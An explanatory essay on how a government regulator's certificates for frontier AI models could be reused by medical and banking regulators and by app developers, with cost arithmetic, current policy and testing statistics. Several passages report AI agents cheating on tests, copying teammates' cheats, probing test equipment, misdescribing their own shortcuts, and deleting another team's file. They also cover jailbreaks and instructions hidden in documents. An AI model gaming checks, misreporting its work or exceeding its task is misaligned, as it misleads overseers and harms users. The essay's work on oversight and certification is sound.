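# Relying on certified frontier models: how a top-level regulator's certificates could support sectoral regulators and application developers

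## Who certifies, who relies, and what the arrangement is for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, on which other companies can build products. Most of those companies did not train the model and cannot look inside it. One proposed remedy is certification, in which a single public authority would test each frontier model, or oversee the testing, and issue a certificate stating what the tests established. Regulators of medicine, banking or aviation, and the companies whose products they review, could then use the certificate in place of some of their own tests. As of December 2026, no country has such a system in full, but parts of it exist in law, in voluntary commitments and in many proposals. In older industries, component makers have passed certificates to product makers for decades.

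### Four parties and one invented product

The frontier developer is the company that trains the model. The top-level regulator tests the model, or oversees the testing, and issues the certificate. The certificate is a statement that a named model, in a named configuration, has specified properties under specified conditions. The configuration is the exact version of the model together with its settings, instructions, tools and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that block or limit harmful outputs and actions. A guarantee is a property listed in the certificate, together with the strength of the evidence for it.

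Two parties below the top-level regulator would use its certificate. An application developer builds a product on a frontier model that someone else made. A sectoral regulator oversees one field of use, such as medical devices, and reviews products in that field. Either party relies on a guarantee when it treats the matter as wholly or partly settled and does not check it again.

Suppose a company of forty people sells a triage assistant to hospital emergency departments. The assistant reads the intake nurse's notes and the patient's account, proposes one of five urgency levels, and drafts a summary for the doctor. The company pays a frontier developer for access to a certified model over the internet, writes several pages of instructions for it, connects it to the hospital's records, and adds a user interface. The medical-device regulator has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough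 to use.

Some of what that regulator needs to know is medical, such as how often the assistant rates a heart attack as a routine case. A certificate for a general-purpose model will not cover that. Other questions concern the underlying model: whether a sentence hidden in a scanned referral letter can make it ignore its instructions, whether the frontier developer can swap in a changed version overnight, and whether the model, once it has access to the records system, ever accesses anything it was not directed to. A bank reviewing a mortgage adviser built on the same model would ask much the same questions about it. The main difficulty in the scheme is how far one certificate can answer them for both.

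### Two reasons for passing guarantees down

The first reason is that the parties at the bottom of the chain cannot see enough of the model to judge it themselves. The triage company only sends text to the model and gets text back. It does not hold the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), does not know what data went into them, and has not read the frontier developer's internal test results. It can and should spend a fortnight testing the model with trick questions, but finding no problems in that time is weak evidence about rare behaviour. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, while developers make the models available through platforms open to every sector, possibly including safety-critical ones. Some tests are also closed to the triage company.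 *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) observes that sensitive cyber and biological testing would require security clearances, which a maker of hospital software is unlikely to hold.

A company may also find a fault in a model that it can't fix. If the model is too easy to jailbreak (with prompts written to get around its safeguards), the triage company can add filters, but only the frontier developer can retrain it.

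The second reason is to avoid duplication. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the British policy writer oliritchie, says that government can ask frontier companies to meet a requirement such as resistance to jailbreaks once, or ask intermediaries "thousands of times". The frontier companies have the expertise and the means to meet it, and the intermediaries have neither. The post compares this to cars, where some rules govern how people drive and others, such as the one on seatbelts, govern how manufacturers build, so each driver doesn't have to test the seatbelt.

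How much could a single round of testing save? Take some invented figures. Three hundred products run on six frontier models. Each application developer spends $0.2 million on checks of the model itself, leaving aside checks of its own product, which makes $60 million in all. Certifying one model costs $2 million, so six cost $12 million. Let *r* be the share of each product's model-level checks that a certificate can replace. In millions of dollars, certification saves 60*r* and costs 12, so it pays only if

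60*r* > 12, that is, *r* > 0.2.

More than 20% of each product's model-level checks must be reusable. At a reusable share of one half, the arrangement saves $18 million net. At one tenth it loses $6 million, and everyone would have done better to go on testing separately. With *N* products spending *c* each, and *M* models costing *k* each to certify, the threshold is *r* > *Mk*/(*Nc*), and it moves a good deal when the assumptions do:

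| Change to the invented figures | Spending on model-level checks | Cost of certification | Reusable share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60m | $12m | over 20% |
| Each product spends $0.02m confirming that the certificate fits it | $60m | $18m | over 30% |
| 150 products instead of 300 | $30m | $12m | over 40% |
| Updates force three rounds of certification per model | $60m | $36m | over 60% |

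Six models shared among 300 products average 50 products each, but some models may have far fewer. For a model with only ten products, the checks cost $2 million in total, the same as its certificate, so certifying it cannot save money even if every check is reusable. On cost alone, the case is for certifying the few models that very many products depend on.

The calculation leaves out at least three things. First, it undercounts the benefit where application developers cannot run a test at all, because the certificate gives them knowledge they could not have bought at any price. Second, it ignores the chance that 300 separate checks, though clumsy, would catch something one central test missed. If the certificate is wrong, every product built on that model shares the error. Third, it ignores who pays, since application developers save money while the top level bears the cost of testing.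 Thomas would fund the testing body through a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers, so that something like the whole chain contributes.

The reusable share, *r*, depends on how the certificate is designed and used as well as on the model. If a medical regulator accepts the certificate but still demands the full set of tests, *r* is zero, however good the certificate is. The choice of properties, the quality of the tests, the wording of the certificate, its legal effect, the pace of updates and the rules on liability can each raise or lower *r*. Whether the arrangement is worth having depends on whether *r* can get high enough, and for which properties and fields.

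### Where the idea comes from

The early proposals had a different purpose. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wanted to protect the public from models that might help someone build a biological weapon or might evade human control. They called for processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility into developers' work, and some means of ensuring compliance. They thought voluntary certification might help with compliance but would probably fall short without government, which could empower a supervisory authority to punish violations or could require licences to deploy, and perhaps even to develop, frontier models. The proposed duties fell on frontier developers. The scheme included little about a medical regulator that might want to reuse the results, though a diagram in the paper showed models being used in many kinds of product. A schematic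 published in 2024 was modelled on aviation, where reliance on certified parts is routine.

Several proposals followed in 2026, and Thomas gives their sequence. In April he proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American securities brokers. In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal governance, and Google's followed the FINRA model. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision, which he wanted running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission.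 In Congress, the FRONTIER Act provides for licensed assessors, and a bipartisan discussion draft from June would, according to the law firm Pillsbury, create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

Under most of these plans, a developer may release a model once it passes a set of safety evaluations. That helps the triage company a little, since a model that failed would not be on sale, but permission to sell a model is a weak guarantee to build a medical device on. Thomas complains that the rival proposals do not describe who checks compliance or what happens when a developer contests a finding.

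One part of his own design comes closer to a certificate that others can use. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, he suggests that the supervising agency keep a public registry of cleared models, tested at public expense, to cut duplicate compliance work. Companies could deploy only registered models. Each company would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) in a way that weakens safeguards or increases dangerous capabilities. This attestation is a small example of a certificate's conditions of use, which are the things an application developer must do or avoid for a guarantee to hold.

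### How things stand in December 2026

The United States has a government review of frontier models, and it is voluntary. It rests on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", an earlier point than public release. Some officials had publicly likened the oversight they intended to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed text goes the other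 way, and nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. (The same month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, by another legal route.)

A medical regulator could hardly rely on the results of this review. The agencies may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not name sectoral regulators or application developers as recipients, and the benchmark is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that "covered frontier model" has no public definition and that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, because they do not depend on developers for funding. Even then, the review would still be about hacking ability. If the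 triage company somehow learned that its model had crossed the threshold, it would know that the model is very good at breaking into computers, but it would learn nothing about how the model handles referral letters.

The second American instrument is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed on September 29, 2026. It is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers. Companies are to run internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models that get into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator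 is to assess them too. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) finds no announced means of enforcing it and describes it as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse. The signatories acknowledge in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

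The accord has since gained a task force, which adopted its charter on October 15. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The sequence is also a little odd, because the companies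 may hire auditors a month before setting the internal standards they are to be audited against.

A more basic reason to doubt that outsiders could use the audits is that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai raises this objection in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. She writes that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and businesses and regulators would not know how far to trust either. She also warns that customers might mistake a favourable report of narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Private certification has begun elsewhere. Desai mentions a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company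 AIUC that combines a conventional audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. But an agent is usually a finished product or close to it, and certifying one product does not remove the need to check the next.

American states have chosen disclosure. Under California's SB 53, which has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, frontier developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this as a way to gather evidence before anyone sets stricter rules. Disclosed evidence is useful to a sectoral regulator with the staff to read it, but the regulator must still judge that evidence itself. A certificate is supposed to relieve it of some of that judgement.

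Britain starts with its sectoral regulators. Its ministers describe "a context-based approach", in which regulators who understand their sectors govern AI at the point of use. The country also has one of the better-known public testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but oliritchie points out that AISI cannot compel a company to engage with it or to act on what it finds. So a British medical regulator can review the triage assistant, while no body above it can compel access to the underlying model. One objection to giving AISI that power is that companies would then tell it less, for fear that a candid conversation could lead to enforcement. The post takes this objection seriously and proposes keeping the tester and the regulator as separate bodies, with strict limits on what information they share, so a top-level regulator may turn out to be two institutions.

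No government has issued a full certificate that others may rely on, and it is hard to see who could issue one next month. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in summer 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. An independent private market in assurance did not yet exist, and the group concluded that government would have to provide the assurance itself at first. The auditors that the six companies hire this month may be the beginning of such a market, though they will be working for the companies they audit.

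### What a relying party has to ask

If the medical-device regulator does have a certificate when it reviews the triage assistant, both the regulator and the company that built the assistant need answers to five questions before the regulator drops any test.

1. Is it the right property? A guarantee that the model will not help anyone make a nerve agent is worth having, and has almost no bearing on whether the assistant sends a patient with sepsis back to the waiting room.
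2. Is the evidence good? "Resists hidden instructions" might rest on fifty attempts by the developer's own staff or on months of attack by outsiders with full access.
3. Does the configuration match? The top-level regulator tested one version of the model with certain safeguards and tools. The triage company has added its own instructions and a connection to patient records.
4. Is the certificate current? The frontier developer may have updated the model since, or somebody may have found a new way to break it.
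5. Who answers for errors? If the guarantee proves false and a patient comes to harm, the loss could fall on the frontier developer, the triage company, the hospital or the public purse, and a party that expects to bear none of it has less reason to ask the other four questions with any care.

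## Deciding which properties of a model to certify

A certificate helps a medical or banking regulator only if what it states is still true in the product under review. The top-level regulator tests a model in its own environment, with its own testers and tools. A triage company then puts the same model into an emergency department, where the input comes from a hurried nurse's notes and the records system. Only some of the facts established in testing will still be true there.

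### A test for passing a property down

Four things change between the test environment and the product: the user, the task, the instructions and the surrounding software. Call any combination of the four *s*, for surroundings. A property *P* of a model can then be one of three kinds:

- *P* is portable if it holds for every *s* that a product could plausibly create.
- *P* is conditional if it holds for every *s* in some set *C*, and the application developer can tell whether its own product lies in *C*.
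- *P* is a product property if the only way to find out whether it holds is to build the product and watch people use it.

The requirement that the application developer can tell whether a guarantee applies is easy to overlook. "Resists hidden instructions unless the attacker is skilled" may well be true, but the triage company can't use this guarantee because it doesn't know who will write the referral letters. It can use "Resists hidden instructions when the product labels outside documents as documents", because it can arrange the labeling and a regulator can inspect it.

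Certifying a part for many uses is demanding, as engineers who do it know. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast "upstream" safety work, in which frontier developers examine a model's general capabilities, with traditional "downstream" engineering, in which engineers judge a system in the setting where people will use it. The car industry's safety standard allows a component maker to analyse a part out of context. One of the three advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor. A car maker might fit one to every wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive the rear wheels only. Covering all those layouts was harder than analysing one real design. The problem is larger for a frontier model, which is used in about as many ways as it has customers, compared with a handful of layouts for the motor.

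### Portable properties

Limits on dangerous capabilities are the best candidates for certification. If expert testers switch off a model's safeguards, give it good tools and plenty of computing time, and still cannot get it to design a working nerve agent, then a triage assistant built on that model will not be able to design one either. This inference holds only if the test is more favourable to the dangerous behaviour than any product would be.

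The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The institute first disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public gets them. Both models solved the exercise, which was the hardest the institute had. No regulator could now certify that these models are unable to attack a company network. It could at most certify that their safeguards prevent them from doing so, which is a conditional property because it depends on the safeguards. As models improve, regulators will be able to certify fewer and fewer things that a model cannot do.

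A certificate that states a limit on what a model can do should also state how much computing power testers allowed the model for each task. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that capability no longer comes from the model alone, but also from the software around it and the computing power it uses while answering. The same model does better on many tasks when given longer to think, so a limit that testers established with an hour of computing per task may not hold for a product that allows a day.

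The security of a model's weights is portable simply because nothing the triage company does can affect it. It matters because, as Anthropic (2026) says in a proposal for American federal law, a model that is safe to release stops being safe once somebody can steal or copy it. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models have no weight security to certify. Training records are portable too, since they describe the past, and fine-tuning only adds to them. A medical regulator would want to know whether the developer trained the model on the same exam questions that the triage company cites as proof of the model's medical knowledge.

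### Conditional properties

A model's surroundings strongly affect whether it refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation and reports honestly on its own work. The clearest evidence concerns cheating, where a model takes a forbidden shortcut to pass a check. The AI Security Institute notes that cheating in this sense need not involve any intention to deceive.

Instructions alone can change how often a model cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning, and 8.5% of the time with a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure. However, eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the harshest wording, and four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the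 web for answers to probing the test equipment. A regulator could reasonably certify that a particular model rarely cheats under particular instructions, but could not assume that the same instructions will help the next model.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, which are models working through tasks on their own, built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate was 94% when that cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the top-level regulator tests one agent at a time and the triage company later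 runs six that share their notes, the guarantee no longer applies, and the certificate should state this limit.

Whether a model reports its shortcuts honestly could matter more to a hospital than whether it takes them. AISI tested five frontier models for forbidden shortcuts in security exercises, and all five took them. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute is concerned about tasks where the user cannot easily verify success, such as summarising a sixty-page patient record. If the assistant read ten pages and implied it had read them all, the doctor would have no quick way to know.

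For refusals, much depends on how many chances the product gives an attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched on December 1, 2026, puts the chance that a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)^*n*,

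which comes to about 13% for ten attempts and 76% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent: attackers learn, and some requests may never work. Still, the same refusal rate means one thing at a nurse's terminal behind a hospital login and another in a free chatbot open to the whole internet. A limit on repeated attempts belongs among the conditions.

### Properties that belong to the product

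*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether a model's medical knowledge carries over when members of the public use it, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the medical conditions that each scenario suggested. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

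When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

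Accuracy fell at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. Of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. Second, participants were not very good at picking out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of them were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

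A top-level regulator should worry most that two cheaper tests, both of which it could run in-house, would have missed this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its human users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

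The study has limits. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. The participants were acting out a written case. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge a model contains and what users get from it. The triage assistant is also operated by a trained nurse, who will probably leave out less than a member of the public does. How much less depends on the nurses, their shift patterns and the screen layout, so a certificate for the model can't include it.

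Whether a model makes lending unfair also depends on how the lender uses it. Suppose two banks use the same model, which misreads payslips in an unusual format that migrant workers tend to have. The first bank automatically refuses applicants whose income it cannot confirm, so the misreading leads to discrimination that merits a regulator's time. The second sends those files to a clerk, so the applicants wait an extra day, but this is not a fairness problem that merits a regulator's time.

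### Is safety a property of a model at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that, with few exceptions, safety isn't a property of the model. Their essay, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. They argue that whether a text does harm depends on how somebody uses it, and that this information is usually unavailable to the model. A phishing email, for instance, is an ordinary email about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology, and propagandists can use accurate summaries of true stories. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse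 have to be outside the model, in places like email scanners.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its context. He says that working out which takes care, and that a blanket statement either way does not help.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to track which new capabilities a model gives an attacker, rather than ask whether it can be misused, since the answer is always yes. Measuring those capabilities would also support a portable guarantee about the dangerous ones. A regulator doesn't need to know a customer's intentions to establish that a model can find its own way through a company's network, so Cullen is right about portable properties.

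Narayanan and Kapoor are right about product properties, and the evidence supports a broader claim than theirs. The AI Snake Oil essay sets aside overreliance on flawed medical advice as outside its scope and allows that studying models makes sense for such harms. But Bean and colleagues found that the models performed excellently on their own, while people using them did no better than people with a search engine. Anyone who studied only the models would have badly misjudged how much they helped users.

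Both sides are partly right about conditional properties. Resistance to hidden instructions, for example, depends partly on training, which only the frontier developer can do, and partly on how the product handles documents. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to hidden instructions and cheating than to misuse. A regulator can reasonably certify a conditional property as long as the certificate describes both the model and the conditions under which the property holds.

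### The company, the model, or the model with its safeguards

A certificate could also cover a company instead of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, in preference to particular models. They mainly object to selecting models by the computing power used to train them. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, whose strength came largely from reasoning at length before it answered. It also released a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Operations are also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training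 data. A company's yearly spending is easier to establish and changes less often.

They add that many of the things a regulator should care about, such as how a developer guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders, are not facts about any model. That is persuasive for weight security and record-keeping, which depend on the company's habits. But their argument is about whom the law should cover and how it should oversee them, whereas an application developer is buying one model and wants to know how that model behaves.

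Gray Swan's cheating test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, the user asks for more free space in a shared store of software files, and an agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using. The rates below combine figures from Gray Swan and Faisal.

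| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is nearly eight times that for Gemini 4 Neon, and Google makes both. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the smaller gaps may be partly noise, but noise won't explain a difference of 55 points. Gray Swan sells private tests to developers, but it pays for these public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A certificate for Google as a company would give the triage company almost no information about which of these models are safe to build on.

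How models rank also depends on the property. Google's newest models do worse than OpenAI's on cheating, yet they were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in outside material. A single overall grade would hide that second result, which matters most to the triage company because it handles scanned referral letters.

Whether to certify the bare model or the model with its safeguards depends on the kind of property. The top-level regulator should certify limits on capability for the bare model, because the guarantee should hold even if every filter fails. It must certify refusals and resistance to manipulation for the full configuration, because these depend partly on the filters. A sensible certificate would probably have three parts, covering the developer's security and records, what the bare model cannot do, and how the configured model behaves. The regulator could renew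 each part on its own schedule.

### What current proposals would certify

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 already mixes units in a similar way. Under it, developers would produce a risk report covering all their models every six months and a separate system card for significant new models. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these. Anthropic chose these risks because the harm is plausible in the near term and would be severe and hard to reverse.

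The framework covers little of what the medical-device regulator needs to know. Whether a sentence hidden in a referral letter can redirect the model is outside the four risks. The regulator also needs to know whether the frontier developer could change the model overnight. The framework requires a new system card only when a model is materially more capable in one of the four areas or has materially weaker safeguards there, so an update that altered how the model reads clinical notes would not trigger one. The regulator's third question is whether the model opens records that nobody asked it to open. "Loss of control" comes closest to covering this, but the framework treats one as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

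Google's plan makes the division more explicit. According to *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026), a new industry-funded organisation would handle frontier risks, while existing consumer, employment and privacy law would handle chatbots and automated decisions. Google also suggests that other countries could accept the organisation's approvals without repeating the evaluation. Gondwe objects that a body focused on American security might give little weight to failures in local languages or to dependence on foreign cloud services. A health ministry that accepted such an approval would learn something about cyberattack risks, but perhaps not whether the model understands local patients.

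The proposals are meant to prevent catastrophes, which creates a problem for passing guarantees down to sectoral regulators. These regulators have least use for the properties that hold most reliably from one application to another. Most of the properties they ask about hold only under certain conditions or belong to the product rather than the model.

### A narrow certificate or a broader one

A narrow certificate would cover only dangerous capabilities, security and records. One argument for it is that these guarantees are the most likely to hold in every product. Another is that application developers lack the clearances to run many of the tests themselves. A short list also suits a government that has few people with the necessary skills. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules covering too many models would draw regulators' attention away from the gravest risks, and the same worry applies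 to rules covering too many properties. A short list is also harder to misread, because people are unlikely to take a finding about nerve agents as evidence of good clinical judgement.

The case for a broader certificate begins with the shared costs that justified the arrangement in the first place. In the invented example of 300 products on six models, application developers spent $60 million on checks of the model, and certification cost $12 million. Suppose that 10% of that spending goes on the matters in a narrow certificate, 70% on conditional properties and 20% on things no certificate can replace. A narrow certificate then saves $6 million and costs $12 million. Now add the conditional properties and assume, pessimistically, that this doubles the cost of certification to $24 million. If half of the checks on conditional properties are reusable, the saving is

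60 × (0.10 + 0.70 × 0.5) = $27 million,

and the arrangement comes out $3 million ahead. If only a third are reusable, the saving drops to $20 million and the arrangement loses $4 million. The break-even point is about 43%. On these figures a narrow certificate cannot pay for itself through savings and has to justify itself as protection for the public. A broader one might pay, provided its conditions are ones that ordinary products can meet.

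A lack of measurements is now a weaker objection to certifying a broad range of properties. Gray Swan alone runs 17 benchmarks, and its nine risk areas include data protection, security and bias as well as chemical and biological weapons. Gondwe gives another reason to certify a broad range. Much of the harm from everyday AI builds up through repeated small decisions spread over several companies, without any single decision breaking an existing law. A regulator that sees only the finished products in its own sector may never notice that a lender's model and a hospital's model have the same fault.

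The case for the broader certificate is stronger, as long as it leaves out properties of the finished product. A line reading "medical accuracy: 95%" would have been roughly true of the models in the study by Bean and colleagues, but it would have misled every hospital that relied on it. Clinical accuracy should stay with regulators that judge the finished device, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. For the triage assistant, the first properties to add are resistance to instructions hidden in documents, a low rate of actions nobody asked for, and truthful reports of what the model has and has not read. The same three would also help the bank with its mortgage adviser. Where the top-level regulator can measure a property but cannot yet say under what conditions the result holds, it could publish the result without guaranteeing it and let each sectoral regulator decide how much to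 rely on it.

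## Testing a model well enough to certify it

To guarantee, for example, that a model resists instructions hidden in documents, the top-level regulator needs a test procedure that ends in a pass or a fail, and a pass must come with enough evidence for a medical regulator to drop its own test. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a procedure in detail. It draws on type certification, the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to approve aircraft designs, and covers only the model, not the products built on it.

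### From authorisation to deployment card

Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a developer applies to the regulator for permission. The application describes the model's design and training data, the timetable, the safety measures, the security of the data centres and the release plans. The developer also predicts how the model will score at several checkpoints during training, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and independent experts checks whether the predictions are reasonable. The developer has some reason to predict honestly, because overestimating brings expensive security that it may not need, and underestimating risks a forced pause when the model scores higher than predicted.

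While the model trains, the regulator and the developer write two documents. The regulator leads on the "certification basis", which lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer leads on a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them. *Certified Safe* recommends that each requirement be specific and testable, and that the whole list be comprehensive. Aviation sets a high standard. One rule requires a two-engine aircraft, once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface, to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Unusual designs also get extra conditions written for them, such as the 32 for the Airbus A380.

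*Certified Safe* does not attempt such a list for AI, and says that a sufficient one would probably be longer than the paper. For referral letters, one line might read: "When the product labels outside documents as documents, the model follows an instruction hidden in one of them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases." That line is specific and testable, but nobody knows how many others the list would need.

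After training, the developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model, including its weights, so it can repeat any experiment. It repeats a sample, preferably without telling the developer which, and can add its own private tests. If the model falls short, the developer can retrain it and redo a large share of the tests, or narrow the planned release until the unmet requirement no longer applies. Narrowing the release takes less work, but it gives the triage company another condition of use to meet. Once the board is satisfied, it issues a "model deployment card" with the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

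*Certified Safe* grades the difficulties in this scheme as shallow, deep or "blurry", which means that nobody yet knows how deep they are. Catching a developer that trains a large model in secret is a shallow problem, because few data centres are big enough to train one. Preventing a developer from deploying a different model from the one the regulator approved is a deep problem. So are writing a complete list of requirements and demonstrating that a model meets each of them, though the difficulty of demonstrating this depends partly on arithmetic.

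### What a clean run of tests can prove

Testers feed the model *n* letters with hidden instructions, and it ignores every one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. So 3,000 clean trials are just enough for a requirement of one in 1,000. They do not show that the model fails that often, but they can't rule it out, and at a million similar uses a day a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures daily.

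| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | one every ten days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | one every three years or so |

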